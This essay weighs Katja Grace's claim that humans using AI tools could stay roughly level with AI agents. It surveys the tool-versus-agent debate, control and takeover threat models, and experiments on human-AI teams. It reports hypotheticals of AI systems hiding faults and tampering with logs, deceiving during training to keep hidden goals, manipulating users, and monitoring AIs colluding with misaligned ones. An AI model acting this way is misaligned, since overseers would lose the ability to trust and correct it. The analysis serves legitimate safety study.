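# Katja Grace's argument that humans with AI tools may keep pace with AI agents

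## What Grace argued and how critics first replied

The researcher Katja Grace co-founded AI Impacts, a project that breaks large questions about the future of artificial intelligence into smaller ones that evidence can help answer. Filan (2021), in *AI's Future and Impacts with Katja Grace*, mentions surveys asking AI researchers when they expect superhuman AI, and data on how fast AI tends to progress. Grace (2022), in *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case*, set out the usual argument that advanced AI threatens human survival ("x-risk" is short for existential risk) and listed the holes she saw in it. AI Impacts published the essay on 31 August 2022, and LessWrong, a forum where much of the debate about AI risk takes place, carried it that October.

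One of the holes is that arguments about AI taking control often compare an advanced AI system with an unaided human. Grace thought the right comparison was with a human using the best AI tools available at the time, and that the AI system might never gain an overwhelming lead over such a person. She offered this tentatively, like the rest of the list, which she wrote as a draft for later reference pages. She said other writers might already have filled some of the holes.

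### The basic case

The argument Grace calls the basic case has three steps. First, if people build superhuman AI, meaning systems somewhat more capable than the most capable human, those systems will probably have goals, because goal-directed systems are useful and training may produce them even when nobody intends it. Second, those goals will probably lead to outcomes about as bad by human standards as an empty universe, because nobody knows how to specify human goals or give an AI system any particular goal, and because most goals supply a reason to gather resources and control. Third, a group of such systems would be able to take control of the future from humans, either rapidly or by slowly accumulating power.

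The argument about tools attacks only the last step. An AI system could have goals, and terrible ones, and still fail to overpower anybody.

Grace leads up to the tools argument by claiming that human power comes from shared knowledge and coordination and has little to do with individual intelligence. A genius in the Stone Age might struggle all day to get a pot of water, while an average American of this century can order drinks from across the oceans. The Manhattan Project took a hundred thousand people several years, even with the help of John von Neumann, a scientist famous for his intelligence. So nobody should expect a system somewhat smarter than one person to outdo a whole society. The tools argument applies this idea to AI by adding that people can also use whatever abilities AI contributes to society.

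### Humans with tools against agents

*Tool AI* does cognitive work on request and leaves the choice of aims and actions to a person. An *AI agent* receives an objective, decides for itself what steps to take, and takes them. Someone using tool AI to arrange a dentist's appointment asks for the free slots in her calendar, then for a list of nearby dentists, then for a draft message, deciding at each point what to ask for next. An agent told to arrange the appointment reads the calendar, rings the practice and settles a time. Grace points out that the two may do almost the same cognitive labour, and that the agent also automates the high-level strategy. People in the field had been arguing for a decade about whether tools could stay competitive with agents, and the computer scientists Boaz Barak and Ben Edelman made a case similar to hers later in 2022.

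Grace begins by remarking that human-level ability is a moving target. Her example is art, where image generators had recently made people much faster at producing pictures. An agent that made art in late 2022 would have been far faster than an artist of 2015, but perhaps hardly faster than an artist of late 2022, who also had the generators. She concludes that if people always have tool versions of whatever AI can do, it is not clear that agents must ever have an overwhelming advantage at important tasks, "though they might".

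The argument depends heavily on that condition, which would fail if a company kept its strongest system to itself or if the tool version arrived a year after the agent. The passage covers neither case. The art example also favors the argument, because a person using an image generator only has to type a description, look at the results and pick one. The human-tool team (one or more people working with tool AI) is nearly as fast as an agent there because the tool does nearly all the work.

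Grace grants agents three advantages over humans with tools. First, there may be no equivalent tool, for instance if nobody can train a sufficiently capable system without an agent emerging. Second, an agent has information about the final goal at every step, which should make each small choice fit the goal better, whereas a tool handling one part of a larger problem lacks that information. Third, an agent can use its own mental abilities with less effort than a person needs to use a separate tool.

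Grace says only that the missing tool and the view of the final goal "may or may not matter much". Her argument is about the interface, and she uses a calculator as an example. A person who can multiply large numbers mentally will do it more often than a person who has to find a calculator. The first person probably makes better rough estimates and buys cheaper groceries. But anyone will get the calculator out for a single large financial decision, and the delay is tiny compared with the time the decision takes. So the interface matters for quick, unimportant tasks, and the gap between agents and human-tool teams could be small when the stakes are high.

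This works for the financial decision because the decision needs few calculations. Suppose each use of a tool takes a person one minute. Twenty calculations would add twenty minutes to a house purchase that takes three months. If a research project requires somebody to read a result and choose the next request ten thousand times, that adds about 167 hours, or roughly four working weeks, and a minute is a generous allowance for reading and thinking. The importance of the delay depends on the number of hand-overs between person and machine relative to the length of the job. Some important tasks have few hand-overs, but others, such as fighting a war or running a large company, consist almost entirely of them.

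### What a smaller gap would buy

Grace's claim is about the size of the gap between AI agents and humans with AI tools, and she says in a parenthesis that she is not claiming humans would be better than AI systems. If agents are only somewhat ahead, there is less pressure for them to accumulate power, any loss of human control comes more slowly, and other forces might stop it altogether. As examples of such forces, she mentions subsidies for human involvement and rules that put AI systems at a disadvantage in the economy. *Rough parity* here means a gap too small to force a rapid loss of human control. Agents could still win most head-to-head contests under rough parity.

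It is also compatible with agents slowly pushing people out, as Grace acknowledges. But her next argument, under the heading "Trust", is that an employer who hands a job to an AI agent does not know the agent's values or how it will behave in a given case. If the values are slightly off, the agent does the job slightly less well. If they are fine but nobody can verify that, the employer still bears the risk, which is a drawback of using the agent. So where agents are not much better, people may prefer the human-tool team.

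The Trust argument works only if humans with AI tools are roughly as capable as AI agents. Distrust makes an agent's output less valuable, but Grace concedes that a large enough lead in ability would outweigh any finite loss of value. The argument also depends on tool AI being easier to check than an agent. That seems right for a sum or a draft letter, but it is much less obvious for a plan that nobody on the team can evaluate.

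Grace described what the world would look like if she were right, which is unusual in this literature. Agents would have substantial advantages at some tasks, such as interacting rapidly with humans and responding to fast-changing strategic situations. Tool AI would do most large one-off tasks, such as advanced science. People working with less goal-directed systems would often do the jobs where trustworthiness mattered. These expectations are fairly definite, and later developments have tested them.

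### The 2023 interview

Grace softened her position the next year in a podcast interview, Hear This Idea's *Katja Grace on Slowing Down AI and Whether the X-Risk Case Holds Up*. She said a human with tools is probably less effective than an agent with the same capabilities built in, because using external systems usually wastes something. But she still doubted that the agent's advantage would be huge.

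She had also started to frame the question in terms of how much of the enormous amount of cognitive labour added by AI would serve each goal. She argued that if more thinking goes into bringing about X than Y, X will tend to happen, though she acknowledged that this simplification ignores money, weapons and all other resources. On this view, a single agent beating a single human-tool team is little evidence of which goals will prevail. The human side has people's own thinking and the work of all their tools, some of which might be keeping dangerous systems in check. It also has much of the work of misaligned systems, since a system that must do what people want in order to keep running puts most of its effort into people's goals.

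I find... 

<!-- Slip: delete the stray words "I find..." just above; the section continues here. -->

The count leaves out quality and timing. A small amount of very good thinking can beat a large amount of mediocre thinking, and a system that works faithfully for years can then stop doing so. When one of the hosts suggested things might stay fine indefinitely if protective tools improved in step with dangerous systems, Grace replied that this was not necessarily a long-term solution, though it can be sensible to rely on finding another solution in the next round.

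The same host pressed her on selection, suggesting that systems with long-run goals should do best and spread over time, so even a few of them might eventually take over. Grace agreed that this effect exists but asked how strong it is next to everything else that determines which systems exist. She noted that the world is full of cows because people breed animals that taste good, even though one might expect animals with long-term goals to survive best. This is a fair reply to anyone who thinks one selection effect settles the outcome. But cows are numerous because humans do the selecting, so the example supports her point only while humans control which AI systems get built.

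Grace still takes the danger seriously. In the same interview, she said her last rough estimate of the chance of the world being destroyed was about 19%, and she thought it might have risen since. In a talk from the same year, *Will AI end everything?*, Grace (2023) again combined arguments and counterarguments into an estimate of the risk.

### The first replies

Erik Jenner and Johannes Treutlein published the fullest early answer, *Response to Katja Grace's AI x-risk counterarguments*, on 19 October 2022. They call a system goal-directed if it fairly reliably brings about some objective, whatever goes on inside it. They say that an AI system that only suggests plans and the human who carries them out together form a goal-directed system, and that their warnings apply to the pair.

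The warnings concern difficult objectives. Any system that achieves something all of humanity currently cannot must find new routes to it, and most such routes include steps like acquiring resources or manipulating people. This danger also applies to a person using AI tools if the person approves plans without understanding them. But if the person can tell a good plan from a harmful one, treating the person and the tool as a single system obscures Grace's question of whether someone with human values still chooses the steps.

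Jenner and Treutlein decline to answer Grace's third group of arguments, which includes the tools passage, point by point. They think the group mostly shows that an AI system slightly better than one person might not endanger everyone, which they grant. But they argue that people will keep building more capable systems until some can overpower humanity, because people want things that are hard to achieve, such as an end to all disease. Competition makes goals harder still. For example, an election is harder to win against an opponent who has a powerful AI system for placing advertisements.

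This answer to Grace is incomplete because it assumes that human capabilities stay fixed. A commenter on the response argued that some AI system could surely take over the world of 2022, but that the threshold for takeover will rise as people get better at controlling AI systems, and that people may enlist some of them to restrain others. Weapons have made individual soldiers vastly more powerful over the centuries, yet no single soldier can take over even a small city. This argument applies Grace's idea of a moving target to defence. The commenter saw the crux as whether AI systems would collude with one another by default.

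Jenner agreed that the response had not dealt with this well, and added two worries. AI might improve too fast for society to adapt, or AI systems might stay within the law while humans, still the owners of the economy on paper, increasingly struggle to get the outcomes they want. He also expected AI to progress much faster than people's skill at handling it, so that people would have to rely on other AI systems for defence. Whether that help will be good enough depends on methods such as having AI systems debate each other before a human judge, and Jenner did not think anyone yet knew how to make those work well enough. Whether people's tools will keep up seems the right question for the disagreement to end on, since Grace never denied that agents will get stronger.

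Other readers objected to the comparison between humans with tools and AI agents. One observed that if humans with tools are powerful, AI systems will eventually use tools too, and invent new ones. Another, commenting beneath Grace's post, argued that if AI is superior to a human, two AI systems together beat a human and an AI system together, and that the human is a "third wheel" in a loop of self-improvement. This follows only if the AI system is better at everything the human contributes, including being someone whom other people trust and whom the law recognises. Even then, it shows only that the two AI systems would be ahead, while Grace's argument is about how far ahead they would be. Another commenter said that adding a human no longer helps the machine in chess, which would need to be checked against the actual record.

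Nate Soares, then head of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which also housed AI Impacts, replied on Twitter with one line for each part of the essay. He wrote that "narrow non-optimizers can exist but won't matter" in response to the arguments that AI systems may not be strongly goal-directed, and that "ribosomes show that cognition-bound superpowers exist" in response to the arguments that AI could not overpower humanity. Ribosomes are the molecular machines that build proteins inside living cells, and Soares seems to mean that nature already contains enormously powerful technology that people lack only because they have not worked out how to design it.

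If so, the ribosome line is a good reply to anyone who thinks there is little left for intelligence to achieve. It does not address the comparison with human-tool teams, because a tool that could design such machines would give its users the same power. The line about narrow non-optimizers is more relevant, although Soares was making a different point with it. If systems without strong goals of their own can never do much, then people using them will not keep pace with agents. Soares gave no argument for the line in the tweet, and said that a longer reply might have been possible in a less harried week.

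## Theoretical arguments over tools and agents

The dispute behind Soares's remark was already ten years old. It goes back to when Holden Karnofsky, then co-executive director of the charity evaluator GiveWell, had to decide whether to recommend the Singularity Institute, later renamed the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. He discussed this with Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn in a conversation that GiveWell (2011) published. A year later, in *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)*, Karnofsky (2012) criticized the institute for neglecting the difference between tools and agents.

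### Display or execute

Karnofsky's example was Google Maps. The program scores several routes on factors such as distance and likely traffic, and shows the user the best one. If she dislikes it, she changes a setting and looks at another.

Karnofsky described both tools and agents as working in two steps. In the first, both calculate the action A that would maximise some quantity P, given a fixed set of data D. A tool then summarises the calculation for the user, including the likely consequences of A and of other actions that score well, while an agent carries out A. Karnofsky thought programmers could separate the two steps in nearly all modern software, so they could nearly always choose to display the answer instead of acting on it. He saw no reason to expect a program that displays its answer to trick anybody, because its instructions do not include making P large in the world.

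Karnofsky argued mainly that tools are safer, and had less to say about whether they can compete with agents. Some people had told him that developers would build agents anyway, to gain power quickly and outrun their rivals. He answered that anyone so reckless would also ignore safety theory, so security measures were needed to stop people launching unsafe agents. That may be sensible policy, but it leaves open how far ahead the reckless developer would get, and Grace's argument depends on that.

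Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of the institute, replied later in 2012. He allowed that a planner that only gives advice might be the best design, but he thought most of the difficulty lay in the step described only as "summarise". If the chess computer Deep Blue recommends a pawn move and the user asks why, the true answer is a tree of billions of possible continuations. And if a planner recommends a DNA sequence for a protein that cures cancer, nobody can confirm by thinking about it that the protein will fold as predicted.

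The builders could require plans that people find understandable, but then the program chooses its words for their effect on the reader. Yudkowsky borrowed an example from a commenter, in which a patient asks for the cheapest way to get rid of a disease. The program predicts that the patient will certainly die soon, and the patient commits suicide in despair, which gets rid of the disease at no cost.

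The protein example is a weaker objection to human-tool teams than it seems, because a laboratory can make the protein and see what it does. People use many things they can test but do not understand. Advice is a bigger problem when the only way to test it is to act on it. The person can then either follow it on trust, which leaves the tool making the decision, or reject it and lose any benefit it offered.

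Yudkowsky also denied that giving advice is the natural role of software. Computers reallocate memory without human approval, and trading programs place orders within microseconds. Programmers keep a human step only where the human's contribution is worth the delay. He thought software that consults people was the exception, though it is the software people notice.

Stuart Armstrong, who had written about question-answering AI with Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom, raised another worry in *Tools want to become agents*. If someone asks a tool for the best plan to reach a goal with the resources they have, one of those resources is the AI system itself, which is clever and perhaps able to improve itself. The best plan for almost any goal is therefore to turn the tool into an agent with that goal. This need not be explicit in the plan, which might just have people consult the tool constantly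 and always do what it recommends.

A commenter objected that Google Maps does not send people to Timbuktu when they ask for Tunbridge Wells, and that a tool told to do one finite thing and stop would stop. The reply was that a tool could suggest a plan and stop, and the plan could still create an agent. That seems right, but Armstrong's argument works only if agents are much better than people at carrying out plans, which Grace doubts. If they are only slightly better, the owner can reject that plan and lose little by taking the next one.

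Karnofsky later changed his position. In 2012 he had suspected that experts ignored the institute because they expected AI to take the form of tools. Karnofsky (2016), in *Three Key Issues I've Changed My Mind About*, gave up this explanation after getting to know the field better. He gives his technical reasons in a longer account, Open Philanthropy's *Some Key Ways in Which I've Changed My Mind*. Reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and error from rewards, might make an effective agent much easier and faster to build than an effective tool. Deep learning also seemed to make it extremely hard to see how a system reaches its answers, and he had counted on being able to see this. He still saw some potential in tools, but now saw a greater risk that they would prove infeasible. That risk bears directly on Grace's condition that people always have a tool version of whatever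 AI can do.

### The slow human step

In *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*, the essayist Gwern makes the fullest case that tools will lose to agents. His first argument is economic and rests on Amdahl's law, a rule from computer engineering that the gain from speeding up one part of a process is limited by the time the other parts take. If a human overseer accounts for half the delay in a trading system, improving the software can at most double the system's speed. The better the AI gets, the more its owner gains by removing the person. Gwern adds that customers want results, so a driver would rather be taken to the destination than given directions.

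A hypothetical example shows how much the human step can slow down a job. The job contains 95 hours of work that AI can speed up by a factor *s*, and 5 hours of judgement. In a human-tool team, a person does the judging at human speed, so the job takes 5 + 95/*s* hours. An agent speeds up the judging by the same factor, so it needs 100/*s* hours. The team therefore takes 0.05*s* + 0.95 times as long as the agent. The last column adds 50 hours of waiting for a laboratory result, which neither side can shorten.

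| Speed-up *s* | Team | Agent | Team's time relative to agent's | The same with 50 hours of waiting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 14.5 hours | 10 hours | 1.45 | 1.08 |
| 100 | 5.95 hours | 1 hour | 5.95 | 1.10 |
| 1,000 | 5.095 hours | 0.1 hours | 50.95 | 1.10 |

Without the laboratory wait, the ratio grows for as long as AI gets faster. With it, the ratio can never exceed 55/50, or 1.10, because the wait makes up most of both totals. Grace's calculator example belongs in the last column, since a house purchase takes months for reasons unrelated to arithmetic. Trading belongs in the column before it. Her prediction that tools would do most advanced science could then hold for chemists, who have to wait for reactions, but fail for mathematicians, who have no such delay.

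Waiting time does less to help the team keep pace with the agent when there are many jobs. Someone who judges for 40 hours a week can keep up with eight of these jobs, and a ninth requires another person. To take on more jobs, the agent needs only more computers and laboratory space.

The formula measures speed and leaves out quality. During the five human hours, a person might catch the one mistake that would have ruined the job, but might also introduce new ones. Gwern notes that human error now causes most airline accidents and doubts that a pilot watching the autopilot makes a flight safer on balance. This is weak evidence, because counting accidents leaves out the ones that pilots prevented. People under pressure can also cut the five hours by judging less carefully, but the team then gives up the human control that made it worth having. Gwern saw signs of less careful judgement in the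 American drone programme, where the air force struggled to find enough pilots and oversight was slowly turning into rubber-stamping.

### Choosing actions in order to learn

Gwern's second argument is that agents will also be more intelligent, because a system that can choose what to do learns more from the same effort. For example, a trial comparing several treatments could give each the same number of patients. An adaptive trial instead uses early results to assign more patients to the treatments whose effects are still unclear, which can improve on even allocation by 50% or more. Gwern finds the same pattern throughout machine learning, where systems do better when they choose which parts of an input to concentrate on, how long to compute, and which examples to train on next.

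However, most of these choices happen inside the computer. Users wouldn't want to approve a program's decisions about which words of a sentence to attend to, so a tool can have all of these refinements. Karnofsky had already covered some of the remaining cases by letting a tool gather data through a fixed set of safe actions, with more freedom as people gained confidence in it. Gwern's argument is stronger for experiments in the outside world, where each result determines the next step. If a person must approve every step, these experiments face the delay shown in the table.

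Gwern also offers what he calls a trivial proof that an agent's best strategy is at least as good as a tool's. An agent can always decline to act and only communicate, so every strategy open to a tool is also open to an agent. He adds the provisos that the agent must have enough data to learn when acting does not help, and a long enough future for the gains from exploring to outweigh the losses.

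The proof is sound on those terms, but it compares an agent with a tool that nobody is using. Grace's team includes a person who acts, and *A* does not include that person's knowledge, trust or legal standing. If we enlarge *A* to let the agent hire or consult people, the agent would match the team, but it would again have to wait for people. The proof also shows only that the agent is "at least as good", so the two could be equally good.

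### Short-term AI and the two firms

In November 2022 Barak and Edelman, in *AI will change the world, but won't take it over*, made a comparison like Grace's but divided AI systems by *horizon*, meaning how far ahead a task or goal requires planning before anyone can judge success. By this definition, designing a bridge has a short horizon because engineers can test the design before building it, while running a country has a long one. Their category of short-term AI is wider than tool AI because it includes systems that act, such as self-driving cars.

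Barak and Edelman asked readers to imagine two competing firms, one with a human chief executive and AI engineers and advisers, the other staffed entirely by AI. An AI adviser can recommend selling a product at a loss and give a reason that people can follow, such as gaining market share. An AI chief executive would be worth having only if it found strategies that were too intricate to explain and that paid off only if the firm followed them to the end. They doubted that such strategies bring much benefit, or that a sensible board would accept them on faith.

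They argued that a powerful system with long-term goals is not enough for AI to take control. Their Hypothesis 2 must also hold: "In several key domains, only AIs with long-term goals will be powerful." Otherwise, future humans can defend themselves with short-term systems that are just as strong.

They doubt the hypothesis mainly because they think extra intelligence helps less as the time horizon lengthens. An elaborate weather model beats a simple one over a few days, but its advantage shrinks further ahead until both do about as well as the seasonal average. They expect the same in business and politics, because both involve so many unpredictable people.

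Long tasks also make agents harder to train. If a system gets its reward only after *H* steps, and each step has a probability *p* of leading to a dead end, the chance of reaching the reward is (1 − *p*)^*H*. With *p* at 1%, that is about 37% for a hundred steps and about 1 in 23,000 for a thousand. Trainers can get around some of this by rewarding progress along the way, so the problem doesn't rule out long-horizon training.

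Barak and Edelman also cited scores from Swedish army entrance tests. Chief executives of companies with at least 250 employees scored about 0.85 standard deviations above the average man, and doctors about 1.2 above, though the executives earned three times as much. They argued that if processing information quickly were the key to leadership, leaders would come from the top 0.1%, about three standard deviations above average.

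This is the weakest part of their essay. Medical schools select students for academic ability, so the doctors' scores partly reflect that selection. The executives' scores rise with firm size, from 0.4 standard deviations above average in the smallest firms listed to 0.6 and then 0.85, as one would expect if ability did matter for running large organisations.

### Where short-term training might lead

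Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher who helped develop the training of AI from human feedback, replied in a comment on the essay. He too thought the inference from chief executives failed, because there are many kinds of cognitive ability, experience matters a lot, and boards choose imperfectly. If anything, he took chief executives' high pay as some evidence that their ability has large effects. But he agreed that AI would probably have its comparative advantage in short, well-defined decisions, and that deliberately focusing on narrow systems could delay the point at which alignment failures become fatal, though not indefinitely.

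Christiano's main disagreement was over Hypothesis 2. Barak and Edelman had assumed that long-term goals would appear because people wanted long-term planners. He described two ways such goals could appear in systems trained for short tasks.

In one scenario, a company trains an AI system to write software and rewards it for how well the software seems to run in the first hour. Some of the highest-scoring programs will hide faults or tamper with the logs. The company discovers this weeks later, marks those cases as failures and trains on them. The system may learn to stop tampering, or it may learn to tamper only in ways that nobody will find later, in which case the company has unintentionally trained it to care about the distant future. Christiano's "wild" guess was a 40% chance of a significant problem of this kind if developers kept using roughly the methods of the time.

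The other route is deception during training. A system that happened to have a long-term goal would have a reason to perform well, so that training would not change the goal. Its behaviour would look like that of a system that cared only about the task. He gave about a 25% chance that this becomes serious soon enough to matter and resists simple fixes.

Edelman replied that the first story requires companies to ignore a danger that would damage their own business, and systems to hide the evidence of what they did almost perfectly. A misaligned AI system seemed to him more like a dishonest employee than like pollution, which harms other people. He thought the second story would have to happen nearly every time to establish Hypothesis 2. Christiano agreed that the outlook is much better if deception is only occasional, but pointed out that people may be unable to tell the deceptive systems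 from the rest.

Barak's answer was to have one system write the code, reward another for finding bugs, and let managers judge each change by a figure they understand, such as how quickly a page loads. Christiano expected companies to work like this. He compared them to laypeople overseeing senior engineers who care only about looking good today, and thought the outcome depended on how far the engineers' knowledge exceeded the overseers'. Defence faces the same difficulty, because if misalignment is widespread, the AI systems that people rely on to contain misaligned ones may join them instead.

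This weakens Grace's argument more than the dispute about chief executives does. Her human-tool team is strong because of its tools, so it needs tools that keep working for it. Christiano made clear that his probabilities are guesses, and he thought it more likely than not that AI would not take over. But a team that matched an agent in every test of ability could still lose control through its own tools.

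### Forecasting and control

Vanessa Kosoy, another alignment researcher, objected to the comparison with weather. Weather varies around a stable long-run pattern, which is why detailed forecasts eventually become useless. Economic growth and technology have so far not settled into such a pattern, so a better planner could do much better than others. Barak replied that one can split such a process into a trend that a simple rule predicts nearly as well as a complicated one, and a chaotic remainder that nobody can forecast. Kosoy answered that processes run on many timescales at once, so a planner can start from the slow ones and work back to what to do today.

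Barak's argument is stronger on forecasting, since a trend that everyone can see gives nobody an advantage. But a planner also changes the future. A firm that invents a new kind of battery does not need to have predicted the battery market, and a thermostat keeps a house warm without a weather forecast. Keeping control of an unpredictable situation mostly takes quick, repeated correction. Human-tool teams can do that too, but it is the sort of work in which the human step puts them at the greatest disadvantage. Another commenter made the related point that an AI system with no advantage at long-term planning could rely on short-term skills where it has one, such as breaking into computer networks.

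In a 2023 response to Gwern's essay, Barak argued that tools and agents specialise. He said developers get most of a system's intelligence by training a very large model to predict fixed data, then add a light layer that makes it useful for a particular purpose. He estimated that for GPT-3.5, the model behind the early ChatGPT, 99.9% of the computation went into the predictor. He also said he had never argued that humans must always stay in the loop or that nobody would build useful agents.

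If most of the ability is in the shared predictor, a tool built on it should be nearly as intelligent as an agent built on it, which supports Grace against Gwern's second argument. But because the layer added to the predictor is light, anyone with access to the predictor can replace that layer and turn the tool into an agent for a small fraction of the original cost. They will be tempted to do so wherever the human step is the bottleneck.

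## Experiments comparing people, AI and the two together

Experiments can measure how much human involvement helps or hurts an AI system's performance. The most useful design gives the same task to people alone, to an AI system alone, and to people working with that system. Grace's claim is about the gap between the last two, but most experiments have instead compared people with AI to people without it.

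### Augmentation and synergy

*The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (2026) distinguishes *augmentation*, in which a person with AI does better than the person alone, from *synergy*, in which the two together do better than either alone.

Suppose a doctor reads 100 X-rays and gets 70 right, while an AI system gets 90 right. Working with the system, the doctor gets 82 right, because she corrects 4 of its 10 mistakes but wrongly overrules it on 12 other X-rays. This is augmentation, since the pair gets 12 more right than the doctor alone, but not synergy, since it gets 8 fewer right than the system alone.

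An experimenter who never tested the system alone would see only that the doctor's score rose from 70 to 82 with its help. The rise would be the same whether the system alone scored 83, which would be close to parity, or 99, which would mean the doctor was making nearly perfect readings much worse. So even a large augmentation effect can't show rough parity between the assisted doctor and the system alone.

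A lack of synergy doesn't refute Grace either, because rough parity allows the AI to be somewhat ahead. The doctor could also have scored 90 by accepting every answer the AI gave. A person can always match a tool's accuracy this way, but then the person no longer decides anything.

### What the meta-analyses found

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) is a meta-analysis that combines 370 effect sizes (measured differences between groups) from 106 experiments published between 2020 and 2023. It expresses each difference in standard deviations so that results from tests with different scales can be combined. On average, people with AI scored 0.64 standard deviations above people alone, but 0.23 below either people alone or AI alone, whichever did better. On a test with a standard deviation of 10 points, those differences would be 6.4 and 2.3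 points.

The result depended on whether people or the AI did better alone. The combination tended to beat both when people were better, but adding a person usually made the result worse when the AI was better. Combining the two also reduced performance on decisions and improved it on creating content. However, *Confirmation bias* (2025), a paper on human oversight of AI, reports that the average loss disappears when only the studies from 2022 and 2023 are counted.

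Those experiments mostly tested older systems that classify or predict. In October 2026 the same researchers published a successor limited to generative AI, *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026). AI agents found the papers, read them and extracted the numbers, and they repeat the search as new work appears. The first release has 1,955 effect sizes from 420 papers, almost none of which were in the earlier analysis. People with AI scored 0.53 standard deviations above people alone. About 9% of the effect sizes (171) came from experiments that also tested the AI alone, and in those the combination scored 0.35 standard deviations below the better of the people alone and the AI alone.

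Strikingly, the pattern survived such a large change in technology. But a shortfall of 0.35 is not overwhelming, and it isn't quite the gap Grace was writing about, because the benchmark is the better of the person and the AI, and so includes experiments in which the person was better. Choosing the better one after seeing the scores also favours whichever was lucky, which probably exaggerates the shortfall a little.

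Other features of the analysis could make the gap look too small. It includes only peer-reviewed papers, so many of the AI systems in it are well behind those of late 2026. A gap in standard deviations is also a poor guide to practical importance. A third of a standard deviation might decide a contest between two trading firms, though it might not matter in a school essay.

Vaccaro and colleagues found that people gained more from AI when the AI was better than they were. As AI improves, people may therefore get more help from it while falling further behind it. Anyone who takes the growing help as a sign that people are keeping pace could be badly misled.

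Combinations of people and AI did better when the two handled different parts of the task, although this result was exploratory and may reflect other differences between the studies. *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy* (2025) looked again at the 74 studies in the first meta-analysis, most of which lacked features that help people learn, such as feedback on how their answers had turned out. It found tentative evidence of higher synergy in studies that gave this feedback. Experiments without feedback give participants no chance to learn when to trust a tool, as people can when they use one at work for a year. But people at work have to relearn some of this whenever a new model replaces the old one.

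### Pooled medical diagnoses

The Max Planck Society's *Human–AI collectives make the most accurate medical diagnoses* describes a study of more than 40,000 diagnoses for over 2,100 realistic written cases. Groups that mixed people and AI systems were more accurate than people alone or AI alone, because the two make different kinds of mistakes.

Combining diagnoses helps when the diagnosticians make different mistakes. If three diagnosticians are each right 80% of the time, a majority vote is right about 90% of the time if their mistakes are unrelated, but only 80% of the time if they always make the same mistakes. So a doctor who is no better than the AI, or slightly worse, can improve the result by being wrong about different patients. This benefit could shrink, since people and AI systems often learn from the same literature.

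Pooling also avoids the problem in the X-ray example, because the doctor contributes a diagnosis but cannot overrule the machine. It therefore does not closely match Grace's human-tool team, in which a person chooses what to do. A written case also supplies the relevant facts at the start, while a doctor in a clinic has to decide what to ask and which tests to order.

### Forecasting

Narayanan and Kapoor (2025), in *AI as Normal Technology*, took a position close to Grace's. They saw no useful sense in which AI is more intelligent than people using AI. They predicted that AI would not meaningfully outperform trained people at forecasting geopolitical events such as elections, "particularly teams of humans and especially if augmented with simple automated tools". They predicted the same for persuading people to act against their own self-interest. One critic, in *AI is Not Normal Technology*,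 said the predictions had already been falsified or soon would be.

Since 2024, the forecasting platform Metaculus has directly compared a team of ten professional forecasters, the Pros, with a team of the ten best bots, which are automated forecasters built on language models. Both teams answer the same questions. For a yes-or-no question, the bots' score is 100 × ln(*b*/*p*), where *b* and *p* are the probabilities that the bots and the Pros gave to what happened. A score of zero is a tie. The table takes the average scores from Wilson (2026), in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, and adds what each would mean for an event the Pros had given a 60% chance.

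| Season | Bots' score against Pros | Bots' probability if Pros gave 60% |
|---|---|---|
| Q3 2024 | −11.3 | 53.6% |
| Q4 2024 | −8.9 | 54.9% |
| Q1 2025 | −17.7 | 50.3% |
| Q2 2025 | −20.03 | 49.1% |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 | 59.3% |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 | 59.8% |

The Pros' lead in summer 2026 was far too small to distinguish from chance (p = 0.935), but four of the ten Pros beat every individual bot.

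It is unclear whether the Pros used AI in this contest. Wilson (2026) explains in *Pros Beat Bots, but the Gap is Nearly Gone* that in the spring season they had three days for each question and could read and discuss one another's forecasts. The procedure neither provided AI tools nor prohibited them. If the Pros used AI, then people with AI tools roughly tied with the bots. If they didn't, people roughly tied with the bots unaided, and AI tools might have put them ahead.

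The bots are faster and cheaper than human forecasters. They had an hour and a half per question. The blogger Scott Alexander points out in *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (2026) that hiring a team of top forecasters costs thousands of dollars and takes weeks. An organisation that needs ten thousand forecasts by tomorrow can get them only from machines.

Alexander thinks AI now equals or beats the best people on traditional forecasting questions. One of his examples is ForecastBench, a benchmark that compares AI with superforecasters, people with outstanding records in forecasting tournaments. The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reached a slightly weaker conclusion. But the superforecasters' score has not changed since July 2024, so the benchmark compares current AI with people from two years earlier, the kind of comparison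 Grace warned about.

In *Not So Fast*, Good Judgment, a company that sells superforecasters' predictions, disputed the result. It had not found language models equal to superforecasters in its client work, though it called this a small sample. It also cited the Pros' large lead on Metaculus, but that lead had vanished by the 2026 seasons.

The Metaculus results so far are consistent with Narayanan and Kapoor's forecasting prediction, because the bots have tied with the Pros but not meaningfully outperformed them. The prediction looks much less likely to hold than it did in mid-2025, when the bots were 20 points behind. Nobody in these comparisons has deliberately given a team of Pros the best bots' forecasts and measured whether the Pros improve on them.

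### Persuasion

The evidence on persuasion is worse for people. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, ran four experiments with nearly 19,000 conversations. In the first, participants rated a British policy proposal, discussed it by text with a person or an AI system trying to persuade them, and rated it again. The human persuaders included 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions, who chose the topics and had about eight hours of paid preparation. The debaters moved opinion by 8.3 percentage points compared with a conversation about something else, and AI moved it 4.6 points more than the debaters did.

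The researchers then let 43 of the debaters practise against the AI, see how well their earlier conversations had worked, and read what the AI would have written in their place. After this coaching, the debaters were still 4.1 points behind the AI. When participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children, AI increased the average gift by about 21 pence, compared with 7 pence for professional canvassers.

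None of the human persuaders had AI help during the conversations. The researchers disabled copying and pasting to stop people from sending text written by AI. That was sensible for comparing AI with people, but it meant the experiments did not test Grace's human-tool team or the teams with simple tools in Narayanan and Kapoor's prediction. They also did not test persuasion against people's own interests, except perhaps in persuading them to give away part of a pound.

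One of the experiments suggests how such a team might perform. The debaters wrote about 54 words per reply and took 95 seconds, while the AI wrote 294 words in under a second. When the researchers held the AI to roughly human length and speed, it only tied with the coached debaters. Its advantage seems to have come mainly from making more factual claims, about 37 per conversation without the limits and 12 with them.

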